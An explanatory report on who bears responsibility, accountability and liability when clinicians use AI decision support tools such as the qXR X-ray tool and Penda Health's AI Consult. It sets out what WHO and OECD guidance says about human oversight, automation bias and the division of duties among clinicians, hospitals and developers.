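# Who is responsible for what when clinicians use AI decision support, and what WHO and OECD guidance says

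## Clinicians, decision support tools and the meaning of responsibility

A decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, mostly reminders and drug warnings that follow fixed rules. Newer tools use machine learning to find statistical patterns in large numbers of past scans, records or texts, then apply those patterns to the patient. The clinician still signs the report or prescription, but software that a company built and a hospital installed now does part of the work behind it. When the result is wrong, it is often unclear who should be held responsible. Pham (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI*, names the clinician, the developer and the hospital as candidates and calls the choice between them legally complex.

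### What the tools take in and give out

qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, is an imaging tool. The hospital's system replaces the patient's identity with a code and sends a frontal chest X-ray to the company's software, which checks it for 29 kinds of abnormality. A copy of the image comes back with suspicious regions marked and labelled, or with no finding at all. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays from five English hospital trusts to see whether moving the films that qXR flagged to the front of the queue would bring lung cancer diagnoses forward. It did not: the median wait was 44 days with the reordering and 46 without. Radiologists had the marked images in both arms, so the trial leaves open whether the marks themselves help.

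AI Consult is a text-based tool that Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built for its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Each time the clinician finishes a field in the electronic record (the complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis, the drugs), the software sends the entries so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. It also sends standing instructions, which contain a summary of the relevant guidelines, definitions of severity and some worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green requires no action, yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

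Evidence on AI Consult is mixed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients in the same network. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days about as often in both groups.

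Use of AI in medicine has spread quickly, but the headline figures cover more than decision support. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians early in 2026, more than 80% reported using AI at work, double the share in 2023. Much of that use is reading and paperwork. According to Becker's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*, 39% used it to summarise research and 17% to help with diagnosis. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, grew from 355 active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a study co-written by three company employees and reported in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Asking such a platform a general question is closer to consulting a textbook; it becomes decision support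 when the clinician asks about a particular patient. Imaging tools are common but unevenly adopted. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, reports in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) that only 10% of medical imaging applications are in use at national scale.

### The four parties

The patient, the clinician, the deployer and the developer all have a stake in any output of a decision support tool, but they differ in what they can see of it and what they can change.

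Patients see almost nothing of the AI tool. In the Kenyan trial, the consent process told patients that an AI tool would assist the clinician, but the screen with the alerts never faced them. In the English trial, notices in the X-ray departments explained that AI was in use and how to opt out, and one person opted out. Patients can give a fuller history, ask questions, or refuse where the hospital allows it, but they cannot alter the tool, and most seem to rely on someone else being able to. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a US survey in which 56% of patients would accept AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it, and 9% would want it without a doctor's review.

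The clinician can read the tool's output and also examine the patient, which the software cannot do. Regulators use the term "human oversight" for arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop a tool, and the clinician's part is mainly to override it. Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians had set aside the advice in 232 of 1,000 red alerts from AI Consult that experts reviewed. But clinicians can reject only the output on the screen. They usually cannot see the training data, the error rate or the threshold for an alert, and few have learned much about them. Thompson reports that in a companion survey of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI at work in the past year and 20% had some formal training in it.

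The deployer is the hospital, clinic or health system that buys the tool, sets it up and puts it into use. It also decides when the tool runs and what triggers an alert. Korom and colleagues report that Penda first considered running AI Consult only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. Testing showed that by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were reluctant to take it back, so Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician leaves a field of the record. It also relaxed the threshold for red alerts about incomplete histories, because the alerts were reasonable but acting on all of them would have changed too much about how the clinics worked. A clinician who sees no red alert cannot tell whether the history was complete or the threshold lenient. Deployers can also review the tool's advice across many patients, which a clinician seeing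 one patient at a time cannot easily do. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice in them.

The developer is the company or group that builds and updates the tool. It knows what data went into the software and how the software performed in testing, and it can change the product for every customer at once. Qure.ai's software stayed the same throughout the English trial, which kept the results comparable, but in ordinary use an update can change performance even if no one at the hospital has changed a setting. The developer has no contact with the patient and receives each image under a code. Unless the hospital reports back, it won't learn that someone whose image the software marked as clear had cancer.

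One organisation can hold two of these positions. OpenAI built the model inside AI Consult, but Penda and the supplier of its electronic record wrote the instructions and set the thresholds. Penda is therefore a deployer and, to a considerable extent, also a developer. The tools also differ in how much outside scrutiny they receive. qXR has European certification as a medical device, whereas Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

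### Role, responsibility, accountability and liability

People use the words "role", "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" loosely, and many disputes about AI in medicine come from confusing them. A role is the set of tasks and decisions that a person, organisation or tool has in a piece of clinical work. Responsibility is the duty to do a task properly, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for one's conduct afterwards. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it.

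A clinical officer prescribes amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, for a child with an ear infection. Her role is to examine the child, choose the drug and set the dose. Her responsibility is to do this properly, which includes asking about allergies, and she has it whether or not anything happens later. If the child has a severe reaction, she becomes accountable, which means she owes the parents and the clinic an answer if they ask what she checked and why she chose that drug. Whether she is liable depends on her answer and on the law. If she asked about allergies and the parents knew of none, a court would probably not find her negligent, and she would owe no compensation, although she still had to explain her decision. If she never asked, the court may award damages, which in many countries her employer would have to pay even though the clinic's managers had no role in the prescription.

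OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* warns that accountability, responsibility and liability are close in meaning and that their meanings vary across cultures and languages. The OECD uses "accountability" broadly, to include the expectation that an organisation will keep its AI system working properly throughout the system's life and be able to show how. An OECD text on accountability may therefore concern duties that arise well before any harm, which are responsibilities in the sense used in the amoxicillin example.

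If the clinic uses AI Consult, the software also has a role, which is to compare the prescription with the record and return a red alert if the record lists a penicillin allergy. The clinic could have given this task to a pharmacist instead, and the division of work would be the same.

A pharmacist understands that a missed allergy could kill a child and that missing it would be her failure, so she has a reason to check twice. The software has a specification, which it meets or fails to meet. If it fails, whoever built it, set it up or relied on it has the duty to notice and repair the fault. AI Consult has no duties of its own, although philosophers disagree about whether some future machine could.

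Giving a reason with every alert does not make AI Consult accountable, because the reason is another output and can be wrong in the same way as the alert. Accountability also involves answering the parents' questions, admitting a mistake, changing one's practice and accepting a sanction. Somebody else has to do all of this on the software's behalf, using whatever records the deployer and the developer kept. The OECD's principle accordingly places accountability on the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI systems.

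Liability depends on legal status. A company can owe damages because the law treats it as a person with its own property. Medical AI tools have no such status. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but the European Commission did not take up the idea. Even if it had, the money for any damages a tool owed would have come from a developer, a deployer or an insurer.

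### A missed tumour

A patient with a lasting cough goes to a family doctor, who requests a chest X-ray. The hospital's imaging tool marks the X-ray as clear. The reporting clinician looks at it, agrees and signs it off as normal. Months later a scan shows a lung tumour, and a second look at the X-ray reveals that the tumour was already visible.

This invented case closely resembles a pattern in the English trial. Among the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, Woznitza and colleagues found 33 whose X-ray was normal according to both the tool and the radiology report. Their median time to diagnosis was 177 days, compared with 38 days for those whose X-ray was abnormal according to both. The 33 normal readings were not necessarily errors, because some tumours do not show on a chest X-ray. The trial's expert re-reading concentrated on X-rays where the tool and the report disagreed, so those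 that both classed as normal were not re-read.

In the hypothetical case, the tumour was visible on the film. The clinician made the final decision after seeing that the tool had marked nothing. The hospital had chosen the tool and decided how clinicians would use it. The developer had built software that missed this tumour, and may or may not have known how often it misses similar ones. The patient had no say in any of this and lost months to the missed diagnosis. Who should answer to the patient, and for which part of what happened?

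Researchers have mostly discussed who is responsible for AI-assisted decisions without testing possible answers. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 27 of which discussed accountability. Thirteen held that the clinician remains responsible. Two noted that vendors, implementers and workflow designers have a growing share of influence over the decision.

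### The standing of WHO and OECD guidance

Two international organisations have tried to set out who should be responsible for what. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Its member states can make binding law through it, as they did with the tobacco control convention of 2003 and the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks. WHO's guidance on AI, however, is non-binding advice to governments, companies and health services.

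The OECD works on economic and social policy, and its main text on AI is a Recommendation that its governing Council adopted in 2019. OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI and counts 47 adherents. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to try to fulfil, but it is not legally binding, unlike an OECD Decision, which binds members. OECD reports have less standing than Recommendations. OECD published its 2026 report on scaling AI in health under the authority of its Secretary-General, with a notice that the contents need not reflect the official views of member countries, and it describes the report's policy checklist as "not prescriptive".

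Courts are also free to use or ignore WHO and OECD guidance. A judge in the case of the missed tumour would apply national law on negligence and defective products, and might treat the guidance as evidence of what careful hospitals and companies do. The guidance gains legal force only when a legislature puts its content in a statute, a regulator makes it a condition of approval, or a hospital writes it into a contract with a developer.

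## What WHO guidance says about who is responsible

WHO published its main guidance on AI in health in June 2021, drawing on the views of 20 experts in medicine, law, ethics, technology and human rights. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, reissued the full text in 2022 as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. WHO wrote the guidance mainly for health ministries and added an annex of practical advice for developers, ministries, hospitals and clinicians.

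The guidance has six principles, on autonomy, safety and well-being, transparency, responsibility and accountability, equity, and sustainability. Most of the guidance relevant to the missed tumour comes under autonomy and under responsibility and accountability. WHO uses "responsibility" more loosely than it was used in the amoxicillin example, sometimes to mean a duty that exists in advance, such as testing a tool, and sometimes to mean having to answer for a harm after it happens.

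### Full human control

Under WHO's principle of autonomy, humans should remain in "full control" of health-care systems and medical decisions. WHO accepts that oversight may vary with the tool's risk, but wants it to be meaningful in every case. The 2021 guidance suggests letting people decide whether to use AI for a particular decision and how much discretion to leave to the clinician. It also suggests that developers build tools that rank several options instead of returning one. The aim is that a clinician can always override the tool, and that people can take back any autonomy they have given to a machine.

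In the case of the missed tumour, the hospital could have used the software only to set the order in which images were read, without showing its marks to the reporting clinician. The developer could have designed it to rank the most suspicious regions of every image, instead of returning this one as clear. The clinician could have reported a suspicious shadow even though the software had marked nothing. All three are forms of human control, but the clinician could exercise only the last.

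The power to override a tool is of little use to clinicians who cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong. WHO therefore includes in the principle a duty to give clinicians the information they need to use a tool safely, and advises ministries to specify that information. The experts did not think clinicians had to understand the mathematics, since doctors already use some treatments before anyone knows how they work. They thought it might matter more for clinicians to know how the developer had validated the tool and whether that validation covers the patient they are treating.

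The WHO experts had no rule for a clinician who disagrees with the tool. A doctor can argue with a colleague and perhaps change their mind, but cannot do this with an algorithm. An algorithm that the doctor always ignores adds little, but the experts feared that giving way to it could weaken the doctor's own accountability.

### Specifying the tool's tasks

WHO's principle of responsibility and accountability begins with clearly specifying which tasks a tool can perform and under what conditions it performs them well enough. WHO then holds people responsible for ensuring that the tool can do those tasks and that trained staff use it under those conditions.

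A specification for a chest X-ray tool might state that the tool reads frontal films of adults, list the abnormalities it looks for, and give the share of small tumours it missed in testing. If a hospital then ran children's films through it, the mistake would be the hospital's, even if the software worked as its developer had described. If the developer knew that the software often missed tumours behind the heart but left this out of the specification, clinicians would have no reason to look harder there. People can use the specification beforehand to decide what to rely on, and an investigator can compare their conduct with it afterwards.

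In its annex, WHO asks developers to define the tool's intended uses, set out who is responsible for what during design and deployment, and decide who will update it. The tool should be tested in the settings where clinicians will use it. Funders, developers and users all have a continuing duty to measure how it performs, and health-care institutions should publish its known limitations and how they decided to adopt it.

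### Human warranty

WHO uses the term "human warranty" for human supervision of a tool at agreed points before and after it enters use. Unlike a commercial warranty, it includes no promise to repair the product or pay for damage. WHO says the idea is also part of a revision of France's bioethics law, which requires clinicians and patients to evaluate AI at critical points in its development and deployment.

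The process starts with a discussion in which professionals, patients and designers identify the points where people most need to check the tool. The guidance does not list these points, so the examples here are only illustrations. For a chest X-ray tool, radiologists might ask for a check on tumours that ribs partly hide. Patients might ask what happens when the software flags something and the clinician dismisses it.

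Some of the checks happen "upstream", before the tool is used. Clinicians and patients could look at where the training images came from, what the developer counted as a correct answer, and how the software performs on the hospital's own films. Other checks happen "downstream", once the tool is in use. For instance, radiologists could re-read a random sample of the films that both the software and the reporting clinician had classed as normal. The English trial of qXR included no such re-reading, so nobody can tell how many of the 33 normal readings in people with lung cancer were errors.

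Under the WHO guidance, the people who do the checking must then use what they find to keep the algorithm's development medically effective, open to questioning and ethically responsible. A regulator or another supervisory authority should ultimately validate the work. A separate principle requires the institution to have a process for dealing with an ineffective tool, which may mean withdrawing it.

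Human warranty can reveal a pattern of errors across many patients, while overriding an output protects one patient. A monthly re-reading might have shown that the software kept missing tumours in the same part of the lung, and the hospital could have warned its clinicians or stopped using the software. This would not have helped a patient whose film was among the first the software read.

WHO does not specify who calls the meeting, how often the checks take place, what error rate should halt use of the tool, or who is responsible if nobody checks. So a hospital that held one consultation before buying the software could claim to have a human warranty.

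### Answering for a harm

WHO's 2021 guidance says that when an AI tool harms someone, the inquiry should identify the "relative roles of manufacturers and clinical users". WHO adds that the law in most countries had not settled how to do this. Hospitals and other institutions also have a duty, beyond their legal liability, to answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain in detail how an algorithm reached its result.

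Patients should have access to prompt and effective redress from the governments and companies that deploy the tools. WHO counts compensation, rehabilitation, restitution, sanctions where necessary and a guarantee of non-repetition as redress. An individual clinician can promise to look more carefully but could hardly guarantee non-repetition, because only the hospital or the developer can change how the tool works or when it runs.

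WHO then introduces collective responsibility, a model in which everyone involved in developing and deploying a tool is responsible for the harm, whatever their intentions and whether or not they could have controlled the outcome. The model addresses the worry that when many people contribute to a decision, "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". The argument is that holding everyone responsible gives each of them a reason to act with integrity and limit the harm. In the case of the missed tumour, both the developer and the hospital would be responsible, even if the developer had tested the software thoroughly and the hospital had chosen it carefully.

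WHO describes the model in only two sentences. It says the model "can encourage" good conduct, which is weaker than advising governments to adopt it.

### Why WHO would not hold the clinician solely accountable

A later chapter discusses why responsibility is hard to assign. One difficulty is what the experts call the control problem. An AI system operates independently of its developers and may change in ways they can claim not to have foreseen, so they may escape responsibility and leave the burden with the patient or the clinician. Another difficulty is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a tool that it is hard to trace a harm to any one of them. The experts also distrusted the ethics codes that technology companies write for themselves, which usually contain promises about future conduct and rarely deal with harm that has already occurred.

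The experts thought it too simple to say that clinicians should answer for any harm because the tools only assist them. A clinician who has been trained in a tool and makes a mistake in using it may be accountable. If the fault is in the algorithm or its training data, accountability may belong with whoever developed or tested the tool.

The experts gave several reasons for not placing all the accountability on clinicians. Clinicians do not control the technology or its recommendations, and they may be unable to see how an opaque algorithm turned the data into a result. Often the hospital chose the tool for them. If clinicians had to answer for everything, developers could avoid accountability and clinicians would become scapegoats. The experts also argued that because companies profit from these tools, it is fair that they share responsibility when the tools do harm.

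The WHO guidance does not exempt clinicians altogether because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. A doctor who expects no consequences may approve whatever the software recommends. When a whole health system adopts a tool, the guidance allows that accountability may instead rest with the government agency or institution that selected, validated and deployed it.

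The missed tumour is hard to classify as either a mistake in using the tool or a fault in the tool itself, because the software and the clinician were both wrong. Many failures of decision support will be similar, since a wrong output usually harms the patient only after a clinician has accepted it. Under WHO's division, two parties could be responsible in such a case, but there is no indication of how much responsibility each should bear.

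### The liability chapter

The chapter on liability begins with the question of whether a doctor should be at fault for following an AI suggestion that turns out to be wrong, or for ignoring one that would have saved the patient. According to the experts, the answer depends on which behaviour a legal system wants to encourage and on the standard of care, which is the level of skill and care the law uses to judge whether a clinician was negligent.

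WHO guidance says that if courts penalise doctors for relying on a wrong output, doctors will use the tool only to confirm what they already think. This protects them from lawsuits but wastes much of the tool's value, which lies in challenging their judgement. If courts do not penalise reliance, doctors may use the tools more widely and learn more from them, but they also lose a reason to resist automation bias. The standard of care also affects use, because doctors will avoid a tool that falls outside it and effectively have to use one that it requires.

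Hospitals could be liable for carelessness in selecting, introducing, using or maintaining a tool, and are generally liable for the mistakes of the clinicians who work for them. A hospital that fails to check a surgeon's qualifications and record can be liable for what the surgeon does, and the experts suggested that the law could impose a similar duty to check an AI tool's record. This would be fair only if hospitals could get the necessary information. The experts also wanted hospitals to have a duty to take back control of an automated process once it shows unforeseen risks.

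The main question for developers is whether software counts as a product. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been negligent. As of 2021, many jurisdictions had hesitated to apply this rule to health-care software. A developer might argue that the software was a service, or that the hospital had used it in a way the developer never intended. The developer might also rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which adequate warnings to the doctor can protect a manufacturer from liability.

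The experts saw advantages in extending strict liability to software. Proving a developer's negligence is expensive, and a patient whose doctor met the standard of care may have nobody else to claim from. Developers would also have more reason to train their software on complete and varied data. But permanent liability for software that keeps learning after it is sold might discourage companies from building the most capable tools. The experts did not decide whether the advantages outweighed this risk, and suggested that WHO also examine compensation funds that pay without proof of fault.

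Under a doctrine called pre-emption, a central regulatory agency's approval of a technology can override a patient's claims under civil law. The experts doubted that the doctrine should apply if the agency had little information about the algorithm, or if the algorithm had changed since its approval.

In poorer countries, courts may also be too slow or expensive for an injured patient, and the developer may have no local office. Where regulators lack the capacity to assess AI tools, liability rules may be the only protection patients have. Penda's patients in Kenya were in a similar position, because the country's device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

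The chapter ends with four recommendations:

- International agencies and professional societies should keep their clinical guidelines up to date with AI.
- WHO should support national regulators in assessing AI tools.
- WHO should help countries to evaluate liability rules for AI and adapt them to their own health systems.
- WHO and its partners should seek international norms and legal standards that protect patients from medical errors.

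None of these states who should pay for a missed tumour. The annex to the 2021 guidance goes a little further by advising ministries to change their liability rules to cover product liability, the personal liability of decision-makers and, where appropriate, the liability of one party for another's mistakes. It does not say how to divide the cost among the parties.

### Whether the parts fit together

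WHO's positions on responsibility can look contradictory. It wants humans to have full control of medical decisions, but it recognises that clinicians have little control over the AI tools they use. It also describes an approach that holds people responsible whether or not they had control.

Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear who controls what. The requirement of full control is about humans in general controlling medical decisions and health systems, while the remark about limited control is about clinicians controlling the tool. A radiologist can have the final word on whether an X-ray is normal without having any influence over what the software marks. The hospital can change the settings or switch the software off, and the developer can retrain it. Clinicians, hospitals and developers can therefore achieve full human control only together, through task specifications, human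 warranty and the power to override.

Collective responsibility also makes more sense if its purpose is to protect the patient. When control is spread among several parties, a patient who has to prove which of them failed may be unable to do so. Under the collective model, all of them would first answer to the patient, and an inquiry into their relative roles would then determine who must make changes and how much of the cost each should bear. WHO does not set out this order, but it is probably the most charitable interpretation, and it agrees with the experts' view that clinicians should not be *solely* accountable.

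It is unclear whether the clinician belongs to the collective. WHO includes everyone involved in the "development and deployment" of a tool, which may or may not cover a radiologist who uses what the hospital installed. If she is included, she is responsible for outputs she cannot control. Others would share the blame, but this is still close to the scapegoating that the experts warned about. If she is excluded, her accountability for automation bias has to rest on ordinary fault, and the model no longer covers everyone who contributed to the harm.

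The argument from incentives is also stronger for some parties than others. A hospital that expects to be held responsible for every wrong output can demand error rates before it signs a contract, so making it responsible may lead it to gain more control. An employed radiologist usually cannot negotiate with the developer. She can read scans more slowly or refuse to use the tool, but neither would necessarily make patients safer.

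It is also unclear whether WHO means collective responsibility as a moral attitude or a legal rule. The liability chapter does not discuss the model. The closest equivalent in that chapter is strict liability for developers, which also applies regardless of fault but makes only one party liable.

The requirement of full control is less firm than it first appears, because elsewhere in the guidance the experts accept that leaving specific, well-defined decisions to AI may be entirely justified if compelling evidence shows that it performs better than a human. For example, software might issue normal X-ray reports without any clinician reading the film. The hospital would still control the policy, because it could end the arrangement at any time, but no human would be there to control or override the individual decision. WHO can consistently accept such software only if "full control" means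 control over the policy, but its demand that clinicians be able to override the tool suggests that the term means more.

WHO's practical advice is weakest where a hospital would most need it, because the annex does not divide duties between the deployer and the clinician. It treats hospitals, doctors and nurses as a single group, and the considerations for that group include access to the source code, knowledge of how the developer labelled the training data, and regular technical review. A nurse could not arrange these things or insist on them in a contract, as a hospital could.

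### The 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which has the same main title as the 2021 text, is about large multi-modal models. These models can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images, and produce several kinds of output. WHO includes large language models, so the guidance also applies to tools like AI Consult. Earlier medical AI usually did one or two narrow tasks, but these models can do many, including some they were not explicitly trained to do. That makes it harder to write the task specification that WHO asked for in 2021.

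WHO describes a chain of developer, "provider" and deployer. The developer builds the general model, and the provider adapts it for a particular purpose, for example by training it further or integrating it into other software. For AI Consult, Penda and the supplier of its electronic record did the provider's work. In WHO's 2021 guidance, however, "provider" usually means a hospital or clinician. WHO notes that an individual health worker can also be a deployer. A doctor who subscribes to such a product herself therefore has the same duty to check it as a hospital would, but lacks the hospital's resources.

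At each stage, WHO asks which risks need attention, which party is best placed to deal with them, and what governments should do. The developer is responsible during the design of the general model, and its tasks include making the training data transparent and designing for accuracy. When a provider turns the model into a health service, governments should define the obligations of both developer and provider. Deployers should avoid using the models in unsuitable settings and should clearly warn of known errors and risks. WHO expects disagreement over who is responsible, but argues that for some risks one party is best placed to act, or is the only one that can.

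This approach is closer to dividing responsibility according to what each party controls than to the collective model of 2021. WHO acknowledges that it leaves a gap, because some risks appear only in use. The outputs are unpredictable and may change over time, or a user may do something that neither the developer nor the provider expected. For instance, a doctor might ask a general chatbot to choose a dose for a child. If harm results, each party could plausibly argue that another was better placed to prevent it.

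WHO gives automation bias more attention in its 2024 guidance. It points out that many users uncritically accept the models' answers, which look authoritative but may be wrong. In 2021, the experts mentioned automation bias mainly as a reason not to exempt clinicians from accountability. In 2024, WHO lists it among the risks to address both when a provider builds a service and when a deployer introduces it, and the measures it proposes include training health workers. Automation bias is therefore partly a problem of product design and preparation, which clinicians cannot solve by effort alone.

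WHO is more direct about liability than it was in 2021. It considers errors and harm inevitable as use spreads, and wants rules that make it easier for injured people to prove their case. Governments could introduce a presumption of causality. Normally an injured person must prove that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. Under this presumption, the court assumes that it did, usually once the claimant has proved certain other facts, and the defendant has to disprove it. In the missed-tumour case, the patient might then not have to show how a fault inside the software led to the wrong reading. WHO also suggests strict liability and no-fault funds as options, but repeats its concern that strict liability may discourage the use of more sophisticated models. It also advises governments to hold developers or providers responsible for false information that the models produce.

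WHO promised to update the guidance as the technology developed. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have issued a later edition or separate guidance on clinical use. UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* summarises a report by WHO's European office on an online dialogue about what responsible AI in health means in practice, with participants from 105 countries. The report's main message is that countries should judge their progress by how ready they are to govern AI, not by how fast they deploy it.

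### How far European countries have acted

WHO's European office (WHO/Europe) surveyed governments in 2024 and 2025 and published the results in *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*. Fifty of the region's 53 countries took part. Four of them (8%) had liability standards for AI in health, according to the office's announcement, *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025). Thirty-two were already using AI-assisted diagnosis, so at least 28 were using it without liability standards for AI in health.

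Patients in those 28 countries may still have had a legal remedy, because ordinary law on negligence and defective products applies where AI-specific standards are missing. But patients and clinicians have no clear indication of how courts will apply that law when a tool and a clinician make the same mistake.

Governments named legal uncertainty more often than any other barrier to adoption. UN News (2025) reports that 43 countries (86%) named it, compared with 39 that named cost. WHO/Europe calls it the "primary" barrier, but the two percentages add up to more than 100, so countries could evidently name several barriers, and the survey does not establish that 86% ranked this one first. David Novillo Ortiz, WHO/Europe's adviser on data and AI, warned that without clear standards clinicians may hesitate to rely on the tools and patients may have no clear way to seek redress. That is plausible,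 but a survey of governments cannot show how clinicians behave.

UN News reports that nearly all governments thought clear liability rules would help the uptake of AI. WHO/Europe has urged countries to clarify who is accountable, to set up ways for patients to obtain redress, and to test AI systems for safety, fairness and real-world effectiveness before they reach patients. Each country still decides the content of its own liability rules.

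## What OECD guidance says, and how it differs from WHO's

The OECD's guidance on AI in health grew out of principles for AI in every part of the economy. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, usually called the OECD AI Principles, for people and organisations that build or run AI systems, and five recommendations for governments. The OECD's Council revised the text in 2023 and again in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. Because the principles are so general, the OECD has since published separate papers on what they mean for health.

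### The wording on accountability and human oversight

Under the OECD's accountability principle, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and for following the other four principles, "based on their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of the art". The OECD defines AI actors as those with an active role in a system's life cycle, including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate the system. The life cycle runs from planning and data collection through testing and use to retirement.

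Human oversight comes under a different principle, on human rights and democratic values. AI actors should introduce safeguards suited to the context, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". Under the safety principle, there should also be ways to override, repair or retire a system that may cause undue harm or behaves in an undesired way.

This wording is weaker than WHO's demand for full human control. The OECD gives human oversight only as an example of a safeguard, and a hospital can have the capacity for oversight without using it on every patient. A hospital that let software report normal films on its own might still have that capacity, as long as staff monitored the results and could switch the software off.

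In 2024, the OECD added that safeguards should deal with uses outside a system's intended purpose and with misuse, including unintentional misuse. For example, a developer could foresee that a hospital might run children's X-rays through software built for adults, and make the software reject them. Under the revised wording, a warning in the manual would probably not be enough on its own.

### Accountability according to role and context

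In the case of the missed tumour, the developer's role was to build and test the software, so it would have to account for the software's performance and for what it told hospitals about the misses. The hospital's role was to choose the software, set it up and watch the results. An organisation with two roles, such as Penda with AI Consult, has to answer for both.

Context affects how much each of them must do. If a radiologist reads every film anyway, the hospital might reasonably check the software's performance once or twice a year. If the same software runs in a clinic without a radiologist, the clinic would need to check more often, because nobody else is likely to notice a miss. The phrase about the state of the art means that nobody should judge a developer by methods of testing that did not exist at the time, and that a developer cannot keep using old methods after better ones become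 standard.

To be accountable, AI actors should also keep records that trace the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can analyse its outputs and answer an inquiry. They should manage risks throughout the system's life, in line with their roles, the context and their "ability to act". A hospital usually cannot retrain the software, but it can tell the developer about tumours that the software missed, and the OECD expects the two to co-operate. WHO's model of collective responsibility, by contrast, applies regardless of how much control each party has. WHO's 2024 guidance is closer to the OECD's approach because it takes into account who is best placed to deal with each risk.

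It is unclear whether a clinician is an AI actor. A radiologist who works with the software every day could be one of the individuals who "operate" it. But in the passage on managing risks, the OECD lists "AI system users" separately from AI actors, which suggests that someone who only reads the output is a user. If the radiologist is an actor, she is accountable for the software's proper functioning. If she is only a user, the accountability principle does not apply to her directly, and her duties to the patient come from medical law and professional rules. It makes more sense to treat her as a user, because she cannot inspect the software or ensure that it functions properly.

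In explaining the principle, the OECD adds that accountability after a bad outcome includes acting to ensure a better one in future. An apology for the missed tumour would not be enough if the hospital went on using the software in the same way. The OECD also notes that "responsibility" can mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome. In that sense, the radiologist might be responsible for the missed diagnosis because her report led to it, even if she had read the film with proper care. Readers who take responsibility to mean a duty could mistake that for an accusation.

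### The 2024 papers on health

OECD's *AI in Health* (2024), a short policy brief, pairs each of the AI Principles with a risk in health care. For accountability, the risk is that it may be unclear who is accountable for managing AI and for any bad outcome. The OECD thought this uncertainty prevented AI from having a "collective and equitable impact".

In the brief, the OECD wrote that it is not yet clear whether the developer, the organisation that bought the tool or the person who used it is liable when AI in health causes harm. It warned that this uncertainty could lead some or all of them to do nothing. A developer might decide not to sell in a country where it cannot estimate the cost of lawsuits, and a doctor might leave the tool switched off. The OECD suggested that governments define liability for the development and use of AI in health, but did not propose a rule.

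The OECD offered no measurements to support its warning, but WHO/Europe's later survey of governments is consistent with it. Governments may not know, though, why a particular hospital declined a tool. The OECD also admitted that few countries had a focused approach to AI in health, so nobody knew how often the tools caused harm.

On the health workforce, the OECD brief claims, without giving references, that studies repeatedly show people working with AI outperforming either people or AI alone. This matters because a clinician who checks every output protects patients only if she improves on what the software would have done alone.

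In *Artificial Intelligence and the health workforce*, a 2024 OECD paper, Almyranti, Sutherland and colleagues present the perspectives of medical associations. They warn that roles will change, that clinicians will need new skills and that AI may automate some functions. They add that developers do not always involve health professionals, and that the resulting tools can increase the workload of already stretched staff. In its 2026 report, the OECD cited another workforce publication as forthcoming that year.

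### Four matters for governments to settle

In January 2024, health ministers from OECD countries called for a framework specific to AI in health. The OECD then convened an expert group with members from 27 countries and from organisations including WHO. The group met six times and developed the 42-question checklist in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health*, a report the OECD published in March 2026 and revised in April. The OECD leaves the questions for governments to answer. Four of the topics they cover relate directly to wrong AI outputs.

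Governments should make clear who is accountable for what, and with which controls, throughout the life of a tool. They should also settle what happens when a problem arises. For a chest X-ray tool, this would mean naming who approves each update, who checks performance afterwards and who can stop the tool. Otherwise, the hospital and the developer might each assume that the other was looking for missed tumours.

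The OECD lists which roles are consulted in the same checklist item as accountability, but consulting someone does not make them accountable. Managers often chart who does each task, who answers for it and who must be consulted. For example, radiologists might advise on how suspicious a region must look before the software marks it, while the hospital's medical director decides and answers for the decision. The OECD wants clinicians and the public to take part at every stage, from design to later improvement, but it does not discuss whether people who were consulted share the accountability. If they did, a hospital could defend a poor setting by pointing out that its radiologists had agreed to it.

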